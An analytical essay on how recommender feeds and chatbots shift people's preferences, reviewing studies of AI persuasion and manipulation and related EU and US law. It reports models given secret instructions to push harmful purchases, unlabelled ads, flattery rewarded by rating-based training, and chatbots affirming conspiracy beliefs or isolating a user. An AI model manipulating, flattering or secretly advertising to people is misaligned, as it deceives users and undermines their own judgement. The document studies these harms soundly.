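Even without that evidence, designers can try to prevent such changes. Carroll and colleagues propose predicting how a recommender would change its users' preferences before its release. They train a model on records of what people saw and chose, use it to simulate how preferences would develop under the new system, and penalise the system for changing them in ways that might be unsafe.

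*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* proposes a standard for safe preference change. Ideally, the standard would be how a user's preferences would develop if she were "omniscient" and had full control over the process, which is close to her enlightened preferences. Since nobody can collect data on such a person, the paper substitutes the preferences she started with and those she would have developed if the app had shown her random items, which it calls natural preference shifts. The penalised system tries to recommend items that suit both of these sets of preferences and also the preferences she actually comes to have.

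They tested the idea on simulated users. The table scores what each system led users to choose, by each set of preferences.

| System | Preferences users end up with | Initial preferences | Preferences after random items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

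The long-term system without a penalty scores best when judged by the preferences it produces and worst when judged by the other two sets of preferences. Adding the penalty greatly improves its results on those two sets but lowers its engagement score by about 30 per cent. The paper describes this drop as slight, but few companies would agree.

The researchers designed the simulation so that users chose more predictably when they had certain preferences, and a system would gain by shifting them towards those preferences. The result therefore shows that the penalty can work, but not that real feeds need it. The method also infers preferences from choices, so if someone watches something on impulse, it may treat the impulse as a preference to preserve.

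Random items aren't a neutral baseline either. If nine tenths of the app's clips are gossip, a random feed will mostly show Ana gossip, and the "natural" Ana may come to like it. In practice, then, this method replaces the omniscient user's preferences with those of someone who has spent months watching a random feed.

### Removing the incentive

Another approach is to stop rewarding the system for changing people. In Ashton and Franklin's summary, Everitt, Carey and colleagues' *Agent Incentives* (2021) proposes choosing content for the user as she would have been if she had never used the system. In the 180-night example, the system would get credit only for the 15 minutes or so of political clips that an unaffected Ana would watch each night, so it would gain nothing by hooking her.

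The benchmark here is what the unaffected person would choose, so it is still a revealed preference, and someone has to predict it. Like other standards based on the unaffected self, it also leaves out the value of good changes, such as a love of astronomy that Ana picked up from the feed.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) distinguishes the ways a clip can raise viewing time. It might hold a viewer's attention now, or it might change her tastes so that she watches more later. The designer decides which parts of her mind the system may not use to raise viewing time, and rewards the system only for effects that don't pass through them.

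This removes the system's incentive to change Ana but may not stop the change. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, even the short-term system pushed users in the same direction as the long-term one, only less strongly. Path-specific objectives therefore suit people who think that manipulation requires something like intent. They don't provide a benchmark for judging whether Ana is worse off, because they allow any change in her tastes, however bad for her, that the system didn't use to raise viewing.

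### Asking which changes people welcome

Ashton and Franklin object that all these solutions ignore meta-preferences. People often want their tastes to change. One of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. A cookery feed that got him to like mushrooms would shift his preferences away from their natural course, but he would be grateful. So we can't tell whether a person welcomes a change by studying what caused it.

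One proposal is for a recommender to warn people how its recommendations might change them and ask whether they mind, much as film ratings warn viewers what a film contains. It could also show people the preferences it has inferred, so that they can correct them. For example, someone who watched a few 1970s musicals might say this was a passing mood.

In January, the app could have told Ana that many people who start watching these clips are watching two hours a night by summer, and asked whether she wanted that. This seems to me the most promising of the technical proposals, because it asks her before the feed has changed her. It requires accurate predictions, though, and a company willing to disclose them even if it loses viewers.

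Ashton and Franklin use people's meta-preferences, or what people want to want, as their benchmark, whether or not those people are well informed. They admit that a recommender might change people's meta-preferences first and then change their tastes with their approval. A meta-preference can also rest on a mistake. If Ana wanted to become angrier because she falsely believed that calm people never vote, respecting that wish would not serve her enlightened preferences.

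Brown thinks authenticity involves understanding oneself as well as acting on desires one endorses. Because feeds rely on behaviour, they often frustrate the desires people endorse, and Sen's objection to inferring preferences from choices applies to feeds too. But feeds can also help people understand themselves. The journalist Ellie House began to think about her sexuality after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending stories and music about women who love women, and she realised she was bisexual.

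The penalties described above might have prevented those recommendations, and so might giving House full control of her feed, since she is unlikely to have requested them. Brown also wants recommenders to give users the reasons for their recommendations. He imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees many posts aimed at conservative women. She concludes that she must behave like one and starts avoiding her relatives, but the app may be showing her the posts only because of the part of London she lives in. Explanations also matter for judging harm, because Ana can't reflect well on her taste for the clips if she is wrong about why she sees them.

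### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence what people want and propose limiting how much. They compare a person's expected preferences at each moment under the system with those she would have had under a baseline. The gap must never exceed a fixed maximum, and the sum of the gaps over time must not exceed a second limit.

Suppose we could score Ana's taste for political clips from 0 to 100, and that over four months the feed left it 4, 12, 22 and 34 points above the baseline. The gaps add up to 72, so a budget of 60 would forbid this feed. The sum penalises small, lasting changes harshly, since a feed that made her 6 points keener on astronomy for a year would also total 72. The maximum in Kanwal and Tran's formula limits the size of the gap, although they describe it as a limit on speed.

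Kanwal and Tran also require that the person endorse the changes in retrospect. This test is weak on its own, because the feed would have shaped the preferences Ana uses to judge it in July. The budget helps by keeping her close to the person she would otherwise have been. They also require that the system not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences, which is the part of their proposal closest to the information condition in enlightened preferences. They tested none of this, and they leave open the baseline, the size of the budget and how to measure a preference. A budget small enough to protect Ana may also be too small to allow an AI tutor to give a bored student a love of mathematics, though they suggest using a human tutor as the baseline in such cases.

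### Reflection inside the feed

*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension of the same name for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos, which people can use without the platform's help. Users write down what they want to see more of and what they want to avoid. As they scroll, the tool asks them whether particular videos fit those wishes, suggests new wishes, and summarises what they have been watching. It hides videos they want to avoid and inserts some that they want. It also watches and likes suitable videos in a background tab so that YouTube's system will recommend more of them, in effect faking revealed preferences that match the user's stated ones.

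Eight people used Compass in up to five half-hour sessions over ten days, while seven used a version in which they had to open a separate page to change their settings. Compass users revised their wishes 11.5 times each on average. The other group made one revision in total, and one person in it forgot the tool existed. About 49 per cent of the videos in the Compass feeds matched what users had said they wanted, compared with 20 per cent in the other group's feeds. Compass users also felt more in control. They rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but these differences weren't statistically significant in such a small sample, which was recruited through personal connections.

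Barua and colleagues say that Compass serves "reflective preferences", which develop as people keep considering their goals and values. This comes closer to enlightened preferences than a settings page does, because people rarely know in advance everything they want from a feed. But Compass doesn't show users whether a video is accurate, and they have little time to think about a question that appears between two videos. If Ana installed it in July, she might well ask for more angry clips. It would probably help her more in January, while she still wanted an evening of cooking.

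### Rules on addictive design

Lawmakers have mostly avoided asking what users would want on reflection. The European Union's AI Act (2024) comes nearest to such a standard. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this seriously impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The test compares a person's decision with the one she would have made without the influence, and its reference to informed decisions brings it close to Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions. But harm is a separate requirement, so showing that the feed moved Ana away from her informed choice would not be enough to establish a breach.

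The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) forbids online platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that manipulate users or impair their ability to decide freely. The largest platforms must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and must assess risks to users' physical and mental well-being. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke this law. It objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations, which it thought could encourage compulsive use. The Commission was concerned with self-control and health, which is closer to the problem Kleinberg and colleagues describe than to a change in what people value.

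New York's SAFE for Kids Act (2024) forbids platforms to show children feeds based on their personal data unless a parent consents, but children can still see posts from accounts they follow. The law treats such feeds as bad for children unless a parent decides otherwise, so no one has to work out what a particular child prefers. Families have also sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube in the United States, claiming that negligent design harmed their children. Their claims rely on injuries such as depression and lost sleep, which a court can recognise whatever the child thinks of the app.

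These rules would do little for Ana. She is an adult, and unless the late nights make her ill, she has no injury that courts would usually recognise. In Europe, if her app were large enough, she could switch to a feed that doesn't use her viewing history. That option would have been useful in January, but by July it would take away the clips she has come to like.

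## Persuasion by conversational AI

A feed influences Ana by choosing what she sees, but a chatbot can argue with her. Suppose she asks one about a rent limit her city council is considering. It answers her objections one at a time, and she ends the conversation more in favour of the limit. If it gave her good reasons, this was ordinary persuasion, and it may have told her things she needed to know to reflect properly.

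Suppose Ana rates the limit at 40 on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly support), and would rate it at 60 after reading all the public information and thinking for a fortnight. The conversation moves her to 55, so she is 5 points from her enlightened view instead of 20. Her neighbour Ben, who lets out a flat, also starts at 40, but he would settle at 20 on reflection. The same conversation moves him to 55, so he is 35 points from his enlightened view instead of 20. The chatbot persuaded them equally, but it moved Ana closer to what she would endorse on reflection and Ben further away.

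An argument is harder to test than a clip because it influences Ben and is also part of the information he needs. We can't test it by asking what Ben would think if he had never heard such arguments, since full information includes the good arguments for the limit. A fair test would let him keep the accurate things the chatbot told him, give him the best case against the limit, and have him think it over without the chatbot.

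### How far people move

In text conversations, AI systems can already persuade people better than skilled humans can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI system that was trying to win them over, and rated it again. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. They later repeated the experiment with professional canvassers.

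| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | How much further AI moved people (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had picked the topics themselves, prepared for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters another eight hours to practise against the AI that had beaten them and to see what it would have said in their place. The AI still moved people 4.1 points further than they did.

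The AI seems to have won mostly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people moved than the number of accurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether people felt that their partner had lied.

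Thirty-seven accurate claims could tell Ana most of what she needs to know about rent limits, but the same number of careless claims might move her just as far. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far people's views moved and did not set out to judge whether the change left them better or worse off. To judge that by enlightened preferences, they would have needed a second group, drawn at random from the same people, who read a balanced, fact-checked case and thought about it for a week without talking to any persuader. If that group had settled at an average of 60 and the AI had moved the average of the people it talked to from 50 to 63, the AI would have brought their average closer to the enlightened one, although it could still have misled people like Ben.

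We also can't treat what people think months later as their considered view. When the researchers contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Some may have thought the matter through and rejected what the AI told them, but others may have forgotten it, including the good arguments, just as participants in deliberative polls seem to drift back to their old opinions.

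In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than people who had talked about something else, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. A donor who can't afford the extra money may have moved away from what she would endorse, even if the children gain far more than she loses. Most readers will still find this influence benign because the cause is good. To find out what the donors would endorse, we would have to ask them whether they still thought the amount was right once they had seen how the charity spends its money and what they could have done with theirs.

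*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring harm. The researchers tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked to a model with a hidden instruction to argue for one side of a question about public policy, investments or food supplements. The others read information cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards the researchers checked whether people had changed their minds and whether they would act on their new views, for example by signing a petition or staking part of their bonus. The model was much more effective than the cards on investments, somewhat more so on public policy and least effective on supplements.

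The researchers say that the outcome of manipulation harms people only if the change it produces is bad for them, but they use the change itself as a proxy for harm. In the investment task, British participants divided £1,000 between two invented funds. One would gain about £80 in a good year and lose about £20 in a bad one, and the other could gain or lose £250 or more. If good and bad years are equally likely, the first gains £30 a year on average and the second roughly nothing, so someone who wants steady growth would do better with the first. But the researchers had the model argue for the first fund with some people and for the second with others, and they counted the model as effective whenever people followed its advice.

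The cards were one-sided too, so a model that did no better than the cards might still have misled people as much as the cards did. A test by enlightened preferences would need a group with balanced information about both funds. It would also need data on each person's attitude to risk. Akbulut and colleagues asked their participants about this, and could use the answers to compare each investor with well-informed people who have a similar attitude.

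### Tactics and bad choices

Akbulut and colleagues also counted manipulative tactics, which they treat as harmful in themselves. They looked for eight, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, and invented urgency. In conversations about public policy, the model used at least one of them in 30.3 per cent of its replies when the researchers told it to, and in 8.8 per cent when they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

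Although the first model used these tactics more than three times as often, it usually changed people's minds no more than the second did. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes, and maligning other people with larger ones. These are only correlations, and the model may have resorted to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting. Still, we can't use a count of the tactics to estimate how much people's views changed, let alone whether they changed in a direction those people would endorse.

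Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, judged people's final choices. They gave 233 participants invented situations, such as buying a fitness tracker on a budget or dealing with criticism at work. Each situation had four options, and the researchers had designed one to be the best and the other three to be harmful. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again. A neutral agent tried to help participants. A manipulative agent had a secret instruction to promote a particular harmful option, and a third agent had the same instruction and a list of psychological tactics.

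| Agent | Switched to a harmful option, purchases | Switched to a harmful option, emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative, with a list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives first-column figures of 35.8 per cent for the neutral agent and 62.3 per cent for the manipulative one, still a large gap.) The list of tactics added little to the effect of telling the agent what to sell.

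For the purchases, the researchers' benchmark is close to what an informed buyer would endorse. They specified what the buyer wanted and could afford, so a tracker that is overpriced, or that needs a subscription exceeding the budget, is a bad choice by the buyer's own aims. For the emotional problems, they used an objective standard of welfare, based on psychological findings that people who deal actively with a problem tend to have better mental health than those who vent about it or blame themselves. That standard is probably right for most people, but somebody who has just had a humiliating day at work might know all those findings and still want to spend the evening complaining to a friend.

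Participants also had to imagine the situations, so the experiment couldn't show what they would want for themselves on reflection. A better version would let people bring their own purchases or quarrels, and would ask them to rate the options a third time after learning what the agent had been trying to do. Sabour and colleagues already had to explain the best options to everyone at the end, so the third rating would have added very little work.

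### What users approve of

Most participants in that experiment thought the manipulative agents were helpful. Among people making purchases, 86.8 per cent called the agent with the secret instruction helpful, compared with 97.5 per cent for the neutral agent. A company relying on customer ratings would hardly have noticed that one agent was working against its customers.

In an experiment on hidden advertising, some users preferred the chatbot that promoted products. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that inferred each user's interests from the conversation and worked suitable products into its answers. They told 179 Americans that they were studying the chatbot's personality, and had them use it for tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Some participants saw no advertising, others saw unlabelled advertising, and the rest saw advertising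 labelled "Sponsored".

Participants rated the version with unlabelled advertising highest for credibility, helpfulness and relevance when it used the stronger of the two language models tested. Some took the product names for references that made its answers more trustworthy. But when the researchers asked about putting advertisements in a chatbot's answers, many participants called it manipulative and intrusive, including people who had not seen any.

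Of these experiments, this one comes closest to giving people a missing fact and asking them again, though the two questions were different. Participants first rated the chatbot and then gave their opinion of hidden advertising. Someone can dislike the practice and still be glad to have heard of a good bread tin. To find out whether the advertisements harmed people, Tang and colleagues would have had to show participants competing products, let them compare prices and reviews, and see whether they still chose the ones the chatbot had recommended. They might have found that participants endorsed most of the products and objected only to the secrecy, in which case the advertising wronged people more than it harmed them.

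Favourable ratings affect later conversations too, because companies use them to train chatbots. In a common method, people rate or compare a chatbot's answers, and a second system, the preference model, learns to predict which answers they will favour. The company then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well with the preference model. If people like being flattered, flattering answers score well and the chatbot learns to flatter, even if nobody at the company intended that.

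Suppose Ana quarrels with her flatmate about late nights and asks a chatbot who was right. Here are two answers it could give, with invented figures for how a thousand users in her position would react.

| Answer | Approve at once | Would endorse it a week later, after hearing the flatmate's side |
|---|---|---|
| Both of you have a point | 550 | 700 |
| You are right and she is toxic | 750 | 300 |

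Training on immediate approval favours the second answer, although far fewer people would endorse it on reflection. The chatbot is like a feed that ranks clips by watch time, except that it maximises people's stated preferences rather than their revealed ones.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and ACS Research Group, examined feedback that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude chose to leave. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could distort their view of reality or take over their judgements and decisions. The researchers also found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more distorting ones higher. They don't claim that this proves flattery is to blame, since people may simply like handing over their decisions.

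Collecting the ratings a week later would reduce the reward for flattery, because people would have time to find out that the advice was bad. It would help less against a chatbot that changes people's preferences so thoroughly that they remain happy with its advice. Alice would have given the assistant that soothed her worries about junk food an excellent rating after a week, and probably a higher one after a year.

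### Values and regret

Sharma and colleagues also studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, and their benchmark is closer to enlightened preferences than the experiments' benchmarks are. They ask whether a conversation leads someone to believe something false, make value judgements that aren't authentically hers, or act against her values. In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into thinking that jobs always matter more than wildlife, or write a letter to the council for her that doesn't express what she thinks. They use "values" to mean deep principles that guide someone across many situations, and they think each person has to discover these for herself.

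To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models classify the conversations and summarise common patterns. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had a severe potential for any of these distortions. The potential was moderate or severe in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 per cent of those about software. In some conversations, Claude told people they were right to believe that intelligence agencies or their relatives were conspiring against them. In others, it wrote series of romantic messages, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before replying, and people apparently sent the messages word for word.

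A conversation with the potential for distortion doesn't necessarily cause harm. A shy man may be delighted with the messages Claude drafted for him, and on reflection he might endorse having had help, as he would endorse asking a friend. The researchers therefore looked for signs of actual harm, such as people acting on a false belief or regretting what they had done. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (about 720) and signs of actions against a person's values in 0.018 per cent (about 270). Some people had sent messages that Claude drafted and later felt that they hadn't sounded like themselves.

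Sharma and colleagues didn't detect a single case in which someone's value judgements had become distorted. Such cases may be very rare, but regret is also the wrong sign to look for, because someone whose values have changed may have nothing to regret. The researchers say their figures are probably too low, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never come back to mention it. The figures are probably even more likely to miss people who are content with their changed values.

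To test a chatbot by enlightened preferences, researchers would have to follow people over time instead of evaluating conversations. They could ask volunteers in January what they care about, then randomly assign some of them to use a chatbot for personal advice. In July, all the volunteers would review their conversations with the chatbot or the other advice they had taken, hear from the friends and relatives involved where possible, and say which decisions they would still make. Those who had not used the chatbot would be the comparison group for any change in values, as the users of the neutral feed were for Ana.

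### Developers' rules

Developers have begun to publish rules about manipulation. Google DeepMind reported early results from Akbulut and colleagues' experiments when it released Gemini 3 Pro, so its published evidence consists largely of counts of manipulative tactics and of people who changed their minds. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave, says that Claude shouldn't flatter people or try to make them depend on it, but it allows reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it themselves.

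The constitution judges manipulation by how an influence works, not by whether it serves a person's enlightened preferences. It forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's reasoning. It adds that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing her, something has probably gone wrong. This approach makes sense because Claude can tell whether it is inventing a deadline more easily than it can tell what a stranger would want after two weeks' thought. Also, a model that was free to manipulate people towards their enlightened preferences could excuse manipulation in any conversation by claiming that the person would approve on reflection.

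In cases of reliance, Claude still has to guess what the user would endorse. If a man asks for his twentieth romantic message of the evening, Claude could assume that he would endorse the help because he keeps asking for it, but that turns the rule back into one about revealed preferences. It could also decide that he ought to find his own words and refuse, which would replace his judgement with its own. Sharma and colleagues warn against this second mistake because they think an AI can disempower people even when it imposes its values with good intentions. Claude should probably ask him once whether he wants messages to send or help with writing his own, and then go by his answer. His answer won't settle what he would want with full information, but being asked makes him think about the choice before he has sent a hundred messages.

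### Article 5 and informed decisions

The ban on manipulation in the European Union's AI Act covers chatbots as well as feeds. Under Article 5, a manipulative or deceptive technique that impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision is illegal only if it causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. If a bank's chatbot invents a deadline and a customer rushes to move £20,000 into an account that charges £3,000 to leave, the trick seems to break the law. If the same trick led the customer into an account that charges £30 to leave, a court would be unlikely to call the harm significant.

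The harm requirement uses a different benchmark from informed choice. The Act's preamble explains significant harm in terms of important effects on people's physical or psychological health or financial interests, and a court can assess these effects without asking what the customer would prefer.

This makes the law easier to apply, but it leaves gaps. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society. If the chatbot cheated a million customers out of £30 each, they would lose £30 million in total. The law also has difficulty with people whose preferences have changed. Suppose a companion chatbot tells a woman called Leah every evening that it understands her better than her friends do, until she no longer wants to see them. If she is healthy, solvent and content, it is hard to show that she has suffered significant harm.

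In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) urged lawmakers to extend the Act's concern with people's behaviour to their preferences, since each influences the other. They also proposed that a decision should count as informed only if the person understands it, has accurate information, isn't being manipulated, and knows how the AI is influencing them. Leah doesn't know how the chatbot is influencing her, so by this definition her decisions to stay at home are uninformed.

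The extension would let a regulator act on a change in what Leah wants before she has dropped any friends. It would also stop the company from arguing that she was only doing as she pleased. The objection is that it might also cover welcome changes, such as a love of mathematics that a student gets from an AI tutor. The tutor would be safe as long as the law still required a manipulative technique. But a regulator would still have to show that Leah's new preference harms her, and just adding the word "preferences" to the law wouldn't give the regulator a way to do that.

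Enlightened preferences could supply the missing test. A court could hear evidence from an experiment in which people similar to Leah who had never used the chatbot learned how it worked and how it tended to affect friendships. If nearly all of them would have refused to use it, this would be good evidence of harm, even though Leah herself doesn't complain. Using such evidence to support a criminal penalty would be risky, because the company couldn't have known the result in advance. It would be more reasonable to use it to order the company to change the chatbot, or to require companies to run such experiments before they release products meant for long personal conversations.

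### Transparency and defensive systems

Tarsney's own remedies don't depend on a court. He proposes "extreme transparency", which would require people who publish AI-generated content to label it, name the model that produced it, and disclose the instructions they gave the model. He also proposes the defensive systems already mentioned, which would add context to misleading statements. Both are only mildly paternalistic, since Ana could still read the original message and believe it.

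Sabour and colleagues' results give a good reason to disclose an agent's instructions, because a single hidden objective caused nearly all the harm in their experiment. Anyone who read that the agent earned points for selling the wrong fitness tracker would have stopped trusting it. However, a company could get around disclosure by training the preference for its own products into the model, so that the instructions would contain nothing suspicious.

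Labels alone seem to do little. When Tang and colleagues labeled their advertisements as sponsored, about half of the participants didn't notice the label, and only a handful clicked on it to learn more. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, earlier research also found that labeling a message as AI-written doesn't make it less persuasive. More of Tang's participants asked the chatbot itself about the advertisements, which suggests that a disclosure would work better as part of the conversation. If Ana asks for a recipe, the chatbot could tell her in the same sentence that a flour company has paid for the mention.

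Defensive systems can do checks that people have no time for. If Ana spent two minutes checking each of the 37 claims in a typical conversation, she would need 74 minutes for a conversation that lasted about 14. A defensive system could check the claims as they appear and read the disclosed instructions for her. Since people can hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, such a system would probably help a lot even if it missed many errors.

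A chatbot can mislead Ben using only accurate claims if it leaves out those on the other side, so checking facts isn't enough. The system would also have to add the missing claims, and then he might have 74 to read instead of 37. A summary would be shorter, but whoever trained the system would have decided what goes into it. We could instead slow the persuader down, which would give people more time to think of objections. When Hackenburg and colleagues' AI had to write like a human, its effect fell by about 4 points. But participants also felt they had learned less, so this would be a poor rule for a chatbot that gives balanced information.

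Tarsney suggests training a defensive system on the conclusions of long inquiry. This seems sensible for factual questions, such as whether a vaccine is safe, because careful people who check mostly end up agreeing. But Ana and Ben would disagree about the limit on rents after any amount of inquiry because they want different things, so a system that learned from people like Ana would push Ben in the wrong direction. The system could also learn to exaggerate, which is what it was meant to prevent. If a slightly alarming note leads more people to the right conclusion than a calm one, the training will favour the alarming note.

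Researchers could also use Tarsney's three-way comparison to check defensive systems, by testing the notes against what people endorse after an inquiry without the notes. On questions of value, they could reward the system only for helping people predict the consequences of each option, and let Ben decide which consequences he minds. He should also be able to switch the system off or choose another, because a single defensive system that everybody used would have more influence over opinion than any of the chatbots it checked.

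Tarsney thinks defensive systems could provide some protection even against more capable future AI systems that pursue their own goals. A defensive system doesn't need its own goals to check a claim or point out an omission, so it has less reason to mislead anyone. It could warn Ana mid-conversation about a false statistic on rents. But it would have much less to point out if the chatbot said nothing false, kept her company every evening, and gradually changed what she hoped to get from their conversations.
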